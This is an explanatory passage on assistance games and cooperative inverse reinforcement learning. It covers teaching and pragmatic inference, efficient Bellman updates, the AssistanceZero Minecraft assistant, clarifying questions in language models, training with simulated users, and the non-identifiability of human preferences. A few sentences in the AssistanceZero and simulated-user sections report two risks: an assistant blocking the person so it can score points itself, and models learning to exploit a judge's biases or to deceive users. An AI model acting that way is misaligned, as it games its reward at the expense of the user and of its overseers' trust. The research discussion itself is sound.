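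These people were told to teach and offered a bonus for doing it well. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) includes a pilot study that hints at how people behave without either. Its 12 participants cooked with two virtual robots, knowing that one expected to be taught and the other would simply observe. Many said they behaved much the same with both, and one described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". The robot that expected teaching did significantly better only in the hardest version, with five recipes, but 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Most participants had a technical background, so other people may teach less readily.

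### From the solo human to the pragmatic assistant

An assistant that expects to be taught can draw stronger conclusions from the same action than one that doesn't. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into assistance games from cognitive science, where researchers had used it to explain how people teach one another. The reasoning can be described in steps, with each player responding to the one before.

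| Player | What the player assumes | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Solo human | nobody is watching or helping | chooses actions for their value to the task |
| Literal assistant | the person is a solo human | infers θ by ordinary IRL and acts on the result |
| Pedagogic human | the assistant is literal | chooses actions for their value to the task and for the response they will bring |
| Pragmatic assistant | the person is pedagogic | infers θ from what a teacher would have done |

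Fisac and colleagues look for an equilibrium rather than stopping at a fixed level of mutual reasoning between person and assistant. In this equilibrium, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses her actions knowing how the assistant will interpret them, and the assistant interprets them knowing that she chose them this way. A modified version of the Bellman update, the step-by-step calculation used to solve MDPs, can compute such equilibria. The person prefers informative actions only to the extent that a better-informed assistant raises the shared reward.

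In one example, the person wants soup, but the assistant initially believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. She takes the same actions whether the assistant is literal or pragmatic, and on her second turn she waits. The literal assistant doesn't learn enough from this and fails to make the soup. The pragmatic assistant infers that she wants soup, because somebody who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach.

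In a version with four recipes and a person with β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the solo human and literal assistant. With a perfectly rational person, the figures were 100 and 71 per cent. At β = 1, they were 29 and 24 per cent, because the person's choices were so noisy that neither assistant could learn much from them.

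Malik and colleagues solved a version of the sandwich-and-soup game and found that waiting is a signal there too. The assistant begins with the meat, which both dishes need, while the person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it is the clearest way to show the assistant that she doesn't want soup.

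An equilibrium of this kind may not be unique, just as two opposite codes work equally well in the lava game. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a red or a blue button to have the assistant fetch a red or a blue object. Starting from the solo human can settle which equilibrium to use, because both players can work out what she would do and use that as a common reference point. But this helps only if the task itself favours one action over another. If the buttons only send a signal, a solo human is equally likely to press either, so a literal assistant learns nothing from her choice and the later rungs add nothing. The lava game has the same problem. People would probably match the buttons and objects by colour, but the rules of the game don't favour that match.

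### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the ladder to solve the block-building problem that a literal robot fails at. The person and the robot each have one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks beside the stack, and the second needs one beside it and one on top. Each correctly placed block adds 1 point, and each misplaced block subtracts 1.

If b is the robot's initial belief in the first shape, a block beside the stack raises a literal robot's belief to at most

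b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It is above one half only if b is above one third, so the person cannot steer a literal robot that starts below one third.

The same thing happens whenever every efficient action for one goal is also efficient for another goal that allows more choice. The more choice the other goal allows, the higher the ceiling. If the second shape allowed ten equally good placements instead of two, the ceiling would be 10b / (1 + 9b), and the person could steer the robot whenever b was above one eleventh.

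A pedagogic human breaks the tie between equally efficient placements. Take b = 0.25, so a block beside the stack raises the literal robot's belief to 0.4. Suppose she expects this robot to choose its own placement by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If she places a block beside the stack, the robot also builds beside it with probability 0.40. If she places a block on top, the robot knows that she wants the second shape and misplaces its block with probability 0.12. Her expected rewards are as follows.

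| What she wants | Her block goes beside the stack | Her block goes on top |
|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A solo human who wanted the second shape would not care which block came first, but a pedagogic human would prefer to start on top, because starting beside the stack might mislead the robot. A pragmatic robot that sees a block beside the stack can therefore infer that the human wants the first shape. As her rationality increases, the robot's belief approaches certainty, however small b was initially.

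The argument works only if the literal robot she imagines sometimes makes mistakes. At b = 0.25, a literal robot that never made any would build the second shape whichever placement she chose, so she would have no reason to prefer one. If it almost never makes mistakes, her preference is tiny, and she has to be exponentially more reliable for her choice to show it. Suppose her own β is 5. After she places a block beside the stack, the pragmatic robot's belief in the first shape rises from 25 to 86 per cent if the imagined robot has β = 1. If the imagined robot has β = 10, that belief rises only to 29 per cent, so the pragmatic robot would still build the wrong shape.

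### When one round is enough

This reasoning could continue to higher levels, with a person who teaches a pragmatic assistant, an assistant that expects this, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the extra levels are unnecessary in some games, because the pedagogic human and the pragmatic assistant are already an optimal pair once both are perfectly rational. Two conditions have to hold. First, no action may be a pedagogic human's best choice for two different goals, so that every signal identifies one goal. Second, the human must be able to signal the goal while the pair still gets as much reward as if the assistant had known it from the start. No pair can do better than that, so the policies are optimal and each is a best response to the other.

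Where these conditions hold, the number of steps needed to find the policies is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. Finding them takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal, whereas a general assistance game requires solving a POMDP.

The block-building game meets both conditions, since the second shape takes the same two blocks in either order. The paperclip game meets neither, because it has only three possible signals for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the informative choice reduces the person's immediate reward by 0.02.

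The 2026 paper's experimental results are calculations for the block-building game, with no human participants. Across a range of priors, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b / (1 + b) as the simulated person became more rational, while the pragmatic robot's belief continued towards 1. These results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show whether real people would choose their blocks as the pedagogic model predicts.

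### If the person is not teaching

A pragmatic assistant can go wrong if the person is simply getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that literal interpretation is the safer assumption. They prove that in any game with a shared payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. pragmatic assistant and pedagogic human
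2. literal assistant and pedagogic human
3. literal assistant and solo human
4. pragmatic assistant and solo human

The proof has three steps. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic assistant does at least as well as the literal one because it is the best response to her. With a literal assistant, a pedagogic human does at least as well as a solo human because she adapted her behaviour to that assistant. With a solo human, the literal assistant does at least as well as the pragmatic one because it is the best response to her. The last two steps imply that a literal assistant with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a solo human.

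In one example, a robot knows that the pavement is allowed and has to infer whether it may also cross the grass by watching a person walk. If grass is allowed, a solo human, who isn't trying to teach, takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially gives a 50 per cent chance that grass is forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is solo, becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain. If she was teaching, the literal robot is right that grass is probably forbidden but should be surer. If she was solo and grass is allowed, she will still take the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then be certain of something false.

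Milli and Dragan then tested both interpretations on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. The robot had to guess which of the eight possible reward functions was the true one. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated people who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one.

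Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach behaves like the model of a teacher. The pedagogic model fitted only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would still have been the more accurate of the two, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy more.

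Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of the teachers, as a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour, did not help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse for inferring what they want. They prove this with a small numerical example, retold here with cooks. Of nine cooks, three want soup and six want a sandwich. Two of the soup cooks reach for tomatoes and one for bread. Two of the sandwich cooks reach for bread and four for meat. Only bread is ambiguous. A model with the correct frequencies gives bread a probability of one third for either dish, so a robot that considers the two dishes equally likely stays at 50 per cent when it sees bread. If the model instead wrongly assumes that two thirds of sandwich cooks reach for bread, the robot infers a sandwich with probability two thirds, which is the correct proportion. The less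 accurate model gives the better inference here because its error cancels the robot's mistaken belief that both dishes are equally popular. With the correct prior, the accurate model would have done better.

The effect of a wrong assumption about teaching depends on the task. In simulations by Malik and colleagues with four recipes, whether the person taught mattered far more than whether the assistant expected her to. The person made no mistakes, and the assistant expected none. When she taught, the pair always made the right dish, whether the assistant was pragmatic or literal. When she didn't teach, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time with a pragmatic assistant and 70 per cent with a literal one. Since the literal assistant's strategy is the best response to a person who doesn't teach, that gap must come from chance or from approximations in the planning.

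The depth of the reasoning may also matter. In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove that if a teacher and a learner reason about each other until they reach an equilibrium, small differences between their assumptions cause only small differences in their plans. They find that models which stop after one or two steps, as the ladder does, are much more sensitive. But a person who isn't teaching at all differs greatly from what the learner assumes, and the ranking that Milli and Dragan prove holds for any two neighbouring levels of the ladder, however high.

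Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach and helping people teach them, as an alternative to having robots interpret people's teaching in more elaborate ways. Some evidence suggests that people can learn to teach robots better. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices computer-generated guidance on demonstrating a movement to a robot, using only eight demonstrations. The robot's learning performance improved by 89 per cent on the skill the novices had practised and by 70 per cent on skills they had not.

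### Performance or control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this objection in their 2026 paper by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, whether or not the model of her is accurate. This holds in the block-building game when b is below one third. A literal robot then builds the second shape whatever she does, while with a pragmatic robot she can get either shape by choosing where to put her block.

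But control is not the same as good average performance, and on that point the objection stands. The payoffs of the game allow a direct comparison. At b = 0.25, with perfectly rational players, the average rewards are:

| | She teaches | She does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1.25 |
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If she wants the second shape but starts beside the stack without meaning anything by it, the pragmatic robot wrongly builds the first shape. The pragmatic and literal robots behave identically when b is above one third, and whenever they differ, the pragmatic one does worse on average with a person who isn't teaching.

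The table also shows that Milli and Dragan's ranking doesn't settle which robot to build, because that depends on how much each gains or loses with the same person and on how likely she is to teach. Here the pragmatic robot gains 0.5 if she teaches and loses 0.25 if she doesn't, so it is the better choice if the probability that she teaches is above one third. In general, that probability has to exceed (1 − 3b) / (1 − b), so the less likely the robot considers a goal, the surer it has to be that an apparent signal for that goal was intended. At b = 0.01, the threshold is 98 per cent.

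This comparison assumes that the robot's prior is right, and the case for control is stronger when the prior is wrong. Suppose the robot assumes a 25 per cent chance that a person wants the first shape, but people want it half the time. The literal robot still always builds the second shape and now averages 1. The pragmatic robot averages 1.5 even with people who never teach, because those who want the first shape always start beside the stack and always get that shape.

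An assistant might also learn some of this from data, without a ladder. The *AssistanceZero* assistant was trained with a fixed model of how people build in Minecraft. In one case it built the walls of a house too high. When the player broke a single block, the assistant inferred the correct height and removed the other extra blocks.

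## Computing what the assistant should do

The coordinator's POMDP is solvable in principle, but in every round the coordinator has far too many tables of the person's actions to choose from. If she has five actions and there are four possible goals, there are 5⁴ = 625 tables. With ten goals, there are nearly ten million. Exact POMDP algorithms compare all the actions at every step, so they can handle only tiny games.

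### Filling in the table one row at a time

Malik and colleagues showed that a planner never has to search through the tables. The person knows both the state and her own goal. If she also knew how the assistant would respond to each of her actions, she could work out her best action without considering what she would have done with a different goal. The planner chooses the assistant's responses, so it can use them to fill in each row of the table separately. With five actions and four goals, it calculates 20 values instead of trying 625 tables.

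The algorithm works backwards from the last round and builds conditional plans for the assistant. A conditional plan σ consists of an action aᴬ to take now and, for each action aᴴ that the person might take, a further plan σ′ to follow afterwards. For every plan, the algorithm stores a value for each combination of world state x and reward parameters θ:

V(σ; x, θ) = R(x; θ) + γ max Σ T(x′ | x, aᴴ, aᴬ) V(σ′; x′, θ)

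The sum runs over the next states x′. The modification is the maximum over the person's actions aᴴ. In the original POMDP, the coordinator's table would specify aᴴ, and the algorithm would have to repeat the calculation for every table.

In the sandwich-and-soup game with two rounds left and nothing prepared, one plan for the assistant is to prepare meat now. In the next round, it prepares tomatoes if the person prepared tomatoes, bread if she prepared bread or did nothing, and nothing if she prepared meat. The values of her first action under this plan are as follows.

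| Her first action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.9 | 0 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0 |

Comparing these eight numbers shows that she should choose either bread or nothing if she wants a sandwich, and tomatoes if she wants soup. Searching through the tables instead would have meant trying 16 of them. The plan is worth 0.9 whichever dish she wants.

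Although the meaning of the person's action depends on her whole policy, this calculation doesn't use the assistant's belief until the last step, when the planner picks the plan with the highest average value under the assistant's initial belief. A plan that responds to tomatoes by making a sandwich has a lower average value, so the planner doesn't pick it.

Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting plan is still optimal and that each step of the calculation needs less time and memory, by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. The method also works for people who make mistakes. The planner then replaces the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by how likely she is to choose each one. This works with any model of her in which those probabilities depend only on the values of her actions, as in the Boltzmann formula.

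The modified algorithm is much faster in practice. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact algorithm took 395 seconds and the modified one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard algorithm ran out of memory, while the modified one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Extra ingredients are harder to handle than extra recipes because they give both players more actions. With three ingredients, the modified algorithm took five seconds, and the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

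The ordinary difficulty of POMDPs remains. If each player has four actions, the assistant has 4 possible plans for one round, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 for two rounds and more than 4 trillion for three. The algorithm can discard any plan that isn't the best under at least one belief, but larger games need approximations. Malik and colleagues therefore applied the same modification to two approximate methods. One calculates values only for a sample of beliefs, and the other simulates random continuations of the game. In a game with four ingredients and four recipes, the second method ran 30,000 simulations and earned an average of 0.63 with the modification and 0.43 without it. The largest game they solved had about 10¹⁰ states. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, such planning is still too slow to run during the interaction, so they study games that a single round of signalling can settle.

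### From six recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Listing every possible goal is impractical when the goal is something like a house. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues developed the Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A person and an assistant move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine types of block. Only the person sees a blueprint of the house. The pair earns 1 point for every correct change to a block and loses 1 for every wrong one. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the design, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

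Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the person, which left a POMDP for the assistant alone, and tried to solve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This standard reinforcement learning algorithm runs many episodes and makes the actions that turned out well more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it was almost useless without it. A simulated person who needed 200 actions alone needed 203 with the first PPO assistant, which built none of the house. The best of many variants built 7 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions to 191.

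This is probably because PPO has to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. If the assistant places a block that has probability p of being right, it gains 2p − 1 points on average, so building raises its expected score only when p is above one half. Early in training it is almost never that sure, so it loses points on average when it builds, and PPO soon learns to build little or nothing. The points that the person gains and loses add more noise. Counting only the assistant's own points helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this changes the game in a dangerous way, because the assistant could then gain points by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

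Their own algorithm separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move. A tree search has to know where each move leads and what it earns. In chess the rules supply both. In an assistance game the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on θ, so AssistanceZero trains its network to predict them. The network receives the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

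- the policy head gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions;
- the value head estimates how much reward is still to come;
- the reward-parameter head gives a probability for each type of block in each cell of the finished house;
- the human-action head gives a probability for each action the person might take next.

The third head makes 10⁴⁰⁰ goals manageable by treating the cells separately. The belief then consists of 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities, and the search can estimate the reward for placing a block in a cell from that cell's probabilities alone.

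Each simulation in the search starts from the current history h and picks the assistant's action with the highest score

Q(h, aᴬ) + c · π(aᴬ | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, aᴬ))

Here Q is the action's average value in the simulations so far, π is its probability according to the policy head, and N counts how often the search has tried either any action at h or this particular one. The second term steers the search towards promising actions that it has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. The search then draws an action for the person from the human-action head, works out the next state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new history, where it uses the value head's estimate for everything that follows. It then updates Q for every action along the way. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search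 tried most often.

Training alternates between playing episodes with this search and adjusting the network to reduce the loss

λ₁ KL(search ‖ policy) + λ₂ (value − return)² − λ₃ log p(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ | h)) − λ₅ log p(aᴴ | h)

averaged over the steps of an episode. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the λs are weights. The first term pulls the policy head towards the choices of the search, and the second pulls the value head towards the reward that the pair actually went on to earn. The third and fifth terms penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true house or to the person's actual next action. The designers can calculate the third term because they choose the house in each training episode, even though the network never receives it as an input. The fourth term keeps the current prediction close to the one the network made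 during play. Without it, the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and in one comparison the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

The same simulated person who had needed 200 actions alone needed 158 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built 27 per cent of the house. The assistant hadn't encountered these houses in training. It did just as well when it used the policy head without any search, so search matters during training but not afterwards.

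### Which simulated person to train with

An assistant that works well with a simulated person may not help a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model was adjusted to be approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three others imitated recordings of five people, who played 18 episodes in total, half alone and half with an expert human assistant. The last three used a method called piKL, which runs a tree search for rewarding actions but starts from the imitation model's predictions and so stays close to them. The imitation and piKL models each came in three versions, based on the solo recordings, the assisted ones or both. The table shows the versions based on both, along with the two reinforcement learning models.

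| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions (cross-entropy) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models that only pursued reward built far too efficiently and predicted people's actions badly. The imitation model predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell well behind real people. The piKL model came close on both measures. To see which model was best for training, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models, then tested each assistant with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants and the two reinforcement learning models the worst.

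They then used the piKL model to compare three ways of making an assistant. In the first, which resembles code completion, a network learned to predict the next action in 10,000 simulated episodes without seeing the blueprint, and then acted whenever it was confident about what the person would do. The second added supervised fine-tuning to teach the network to imitate the expert human assistant, and the third was AssistanceZero.

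| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Simulated person's actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2% | 240 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 |

In the study with real players, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant's 1.7 and the expert's 4.0.

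The comparison is less favourable to assistance games than it looks. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded episodes of the expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person throughout training, so some of the gap may come from the amount of practice. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people usually compare single responses, but more than half of an assistant's actions in this game are movements, and people would find it hard to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. The study shows that assistance games can work at this scale, without establishing that they beat the method companies use.

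### Learning together without a simulator

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need no simulated person, because in their simplified game the person and the assistant learn by playing. Their measure of success is assistance regret, which after T rounds, each with its own θₜ, is

α · max Σ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σ r(πᴴₜ, πᴬₜ; θₜ)

The first sum is what the best fixed policy pair would have earned with the same sequence of wants, and the second is what the two players earned while learning. The factor α is the fraction of the best result they aim for. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

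Searching for the best pair is hard even for a single planner. With ten possible wants and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. Here too, the person's half is easy, because once the assistant's policy is fixed, she can choose her best action for each want separately. That leaves 5⁵ = 3,125 assistant policies to search, but this number still grows exponentially with the number of actions the person has.

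The fraction 1 − 1/e comes from how much a greedy planner gains at each step. In the example with three buttons, each of which needs a playlist, the planner first picks the playlist with the most songs, then twice adds the one that contributes the most new songs. At every step, at least one playlist from the best set of three would close a third or more of the gap between the planner's coverage and that set's coverage, so the greedy choice does too. After three steps, the remaining gap is at most (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, of the best possible coverage. With k buttons it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which rises towards 1/e, or about 37 per cent, as k grows. The planner therefore always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

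The argument relies on diminishing returns, meaning here that a playlist never adds more songs to a large collection than to a small one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study has this property, even when the person's own action also earns reward. In that case, greedy choice guarantees only half of the best result. Their algorithm instead optimises over fractional mixtures of the assistant's policies, then randomly rounds the mixture to a definite policy, which preserves the 63 per cent guarantee on average.

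How fast the two players learn depends on how often the person's algorithm changes its plan, which is only about √T times in T rounds. After each change, the assistant has to discover its half of the new plan. When the best policy changes p times, standard learning algorithms have a regret of about √(Tp), which is the reward they lose compared with a player who always knew the best policy. Here p is about √T, so regret grows as T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. If the players share a code, the person can announce each new plan through a short sequence of actions. The assistant then doesn't have to discover its half, and regret grows only as T^(1/2). No algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

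The 63 per cent limit on fast planning also applies to fast learning, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which is widely believed to be false. Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections of sets in which some k sets cover everything from those in which no k sets cover much more than 63 per cent. Suppose two players could quickly learn to earn more than 63 per cent of the best reward. A computer could then turn any such collection into an assistance game, simulate both players, and use their average score to tell which kind of collection it was. Because that problem is NP-hard, this would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

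The guarantees are weak at realistic scales. If each player has five actions and the bound's unspecified constant is 1, the T^(3/4) guarantee rules out no outcome until the players have completed more than a trillion rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

### Assistants that converse

With a language model, θ can be any goal a user could describe in words, so nobody can list the possible goals or write down their prior probabilities. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversational assistance game in which messages count as actions and the effort of reading questions and writing answers reduces the shared reward. Its method, REVOIR, approximates the solution during the conversation and requires no training.

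REVOIR has a language model propose a few hypotheses about what the user means and score how well each fits the conversation so far. These weighted hypotheses are the system's belief. For each question it might ask, REVOIR simulates the user's answer under the different hypotheses, updates the belief, and estimates how good the best response would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

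The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose an assistant is 60 per cent sure of what a user means, and that either a question or a correction would make it certain. The right answer scores 1, asking a question subtracts 0.1, and needing a correction subtracts 0.2. If the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, answering immediately scores 0.6 on average and asking first scores 0.9. If the user can correct the answer, answering immediately scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, which is better than asking. In tests on ambiguous factual questions with a small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked less as their reasoning effort increased, seemingly because the extra effort went into improving the answer to one interpretation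 of the question.

Other methods train models to ask questions, usually by rewarding the quality of the answers that follow. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this training typically assumes a fixed penalty for every question. They compared REVOIR with one of these methods, ReflectionDPO, which fine-tunes a model to ask questions that help it imitate an assistant who knows the user's preferences. In simulated cooking tasks where the user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, ReflectionDPO satisfied 44 per cent of them. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent with about a fifth as many questions when it had examples of other users' preferences, and about 50 per cent without them. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose benefit depends on a second one.

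Language models can do the same calculations in a physical task. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a structure from coloured pieces. Each knew only how it should look from one side, so the robot had private information too. A language model predicted what the person would do for every view she might have, and a second step compared these predictions with her actual moves to infer which view she had. Ordinary code checked that each piece the robot planned to place would fit and have support. The pairs finished in fewer steps with this system than with a version that didn't infer the person's view or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the pilot study had only five participants.

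### Training with simulated users

The alternative is to train the language model in an assistance game, as AssistanceZero does in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how this might work. The designers collect many written task descriptions, which serve as θ. One language model receives a description and acts as the user. The assistant sees only the conversation, and a third model, which is also given the description, judges at the end whether the task is complete. In a version for programming, θ would be a set of tests the finished code must pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to fix even bugs the user would never notice.

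Laidlaw and colleagues expect cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to have two advantages over reinforcement learning from human feedback. An assistant rewarded for the whole conversation has a reason to ask questions early on. It also gains less from deceiving the user, because a judge who knows the real task would still give it a low score.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) followed most of this recipe, although their purpose was to compare simulated users. They summarised the goals behind real conversations with chatbots, gave each goal to a simulated user and two judges, and hid it from the assistant, a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the assistant by reinforcement learning on conversations of up to five exchanges, with one score for each conversation. *Training User Simulators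 with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a variant that uses the average rating across all turns as the reward.

Whether the training helped real people depended on the choice of simulated user. Suh and colleagues compared a language model instructed to play a user, which is the most common approach, with one they had fine-tuned on what real users wrote. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model to the untrained one 58 per cent of the time. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model had its largest advantage over the other trained assistant in creative writing and other open-ended tasks, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics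 or programming.

An assistant still has an incentive to please the judge even when the judge knows the user's goal. Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and for the benchmark, because an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of the model that scores it.

Role-playing models tend to be cooperative, clear and predictable, while real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, improved the resulting assistant but didn't close the gap. Using a larger role-playing model didn't improve the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned one did. The assistants trained with role-players also did much worse when Suh and colleagues paired them with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still did well with role-players it hadn't trained with.

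## When the model of the human is wrong

Every assistant described so far infers what a person wants from what she does, using a model of how she turns wants into actions. That model can be wrong because it mistakes a busy person for a teacher, but also because it overlooks that she is optimistic, short-sighted or still finding out what she likes. A model fitted to recordings of people can predict her actions well without identifying what she wants, because different combinations of wants and mistakes can produce the same actions.

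### Wants and mistakes that look alike

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. Even a robot that watches her forever learns only her policy, p(R), and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, four different pairs fit an owner who starts her coffee machine every morning.

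| How she plans | What she wants | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest value | filter cup 10, instant cup 6 | filter coffee |
| takes the action with the lowest value | filter cup −10, instant cup −6 | no coffee |
| starts the machine whatever she wants | nothing matters to her | anything |
| takes whatever pays most at once | 1 for pressing the start button | letting her press it |

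In the second row, starting the machine is worth −8.1 to the owner and instant coffee −6, so if she is perfectly anti-rational, she starts the machine. An anti-rational planner with reward −R acts exactly like a rational one with reward R in every environment, so Amin and Singh's remedy of varying the environment cannot distinguish the two.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. Turning (p, R) into its opposite takes only two minus signs. The pair in the third row is close to the shortest possible, because its program only has to reproduce her behaviour, which the program for any other pair must also be able to do. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that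 a realistic account of her would be longer. It would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair short.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that a robot needs normative assumptions about what people want or how well they plan, which it cannot get from observing behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker and calls Bob's bet with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She may want the money and be judging by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging by his confidence that he has the winning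 cards. Someone who could examine the algorithm in her head could tell which explanation was right only if they already knew what its parts meant.

The weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out an owner who hates coffee and makes it by mistake. Milder errors are harder to rule out. Suppose one owner values a filter cup at 8 and knows that the machine jams one time in ten, while another values it at 7.2 and believes that the machine never jams. Starting the machine seems worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48 to the first owner and 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 to the second, so both choose between filter and instant in exactly the same way, even if their choices are noisy. But the machine does jam, so starting it is really worth only 5.83 to the second owner, and a helpful robot would make her instant.

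With more data, the robot can tell these two owners apart if it finds a choice that the bias doesn't affect. With a full pot already on the counter, jams no longer matter. If both owners are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the optimist now picks filter coffee 77 per cent of the time and the other owner 88 per cent. This inference still assumes that both owners have the same β and that optimism affects only beliefs about the machine.

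### When ambiguity is harmless

Even with the right model of the person, some ambiguity about their objective remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how much remains given unlimited data of several kinds, and when it affects the intended use of the inferred reward.

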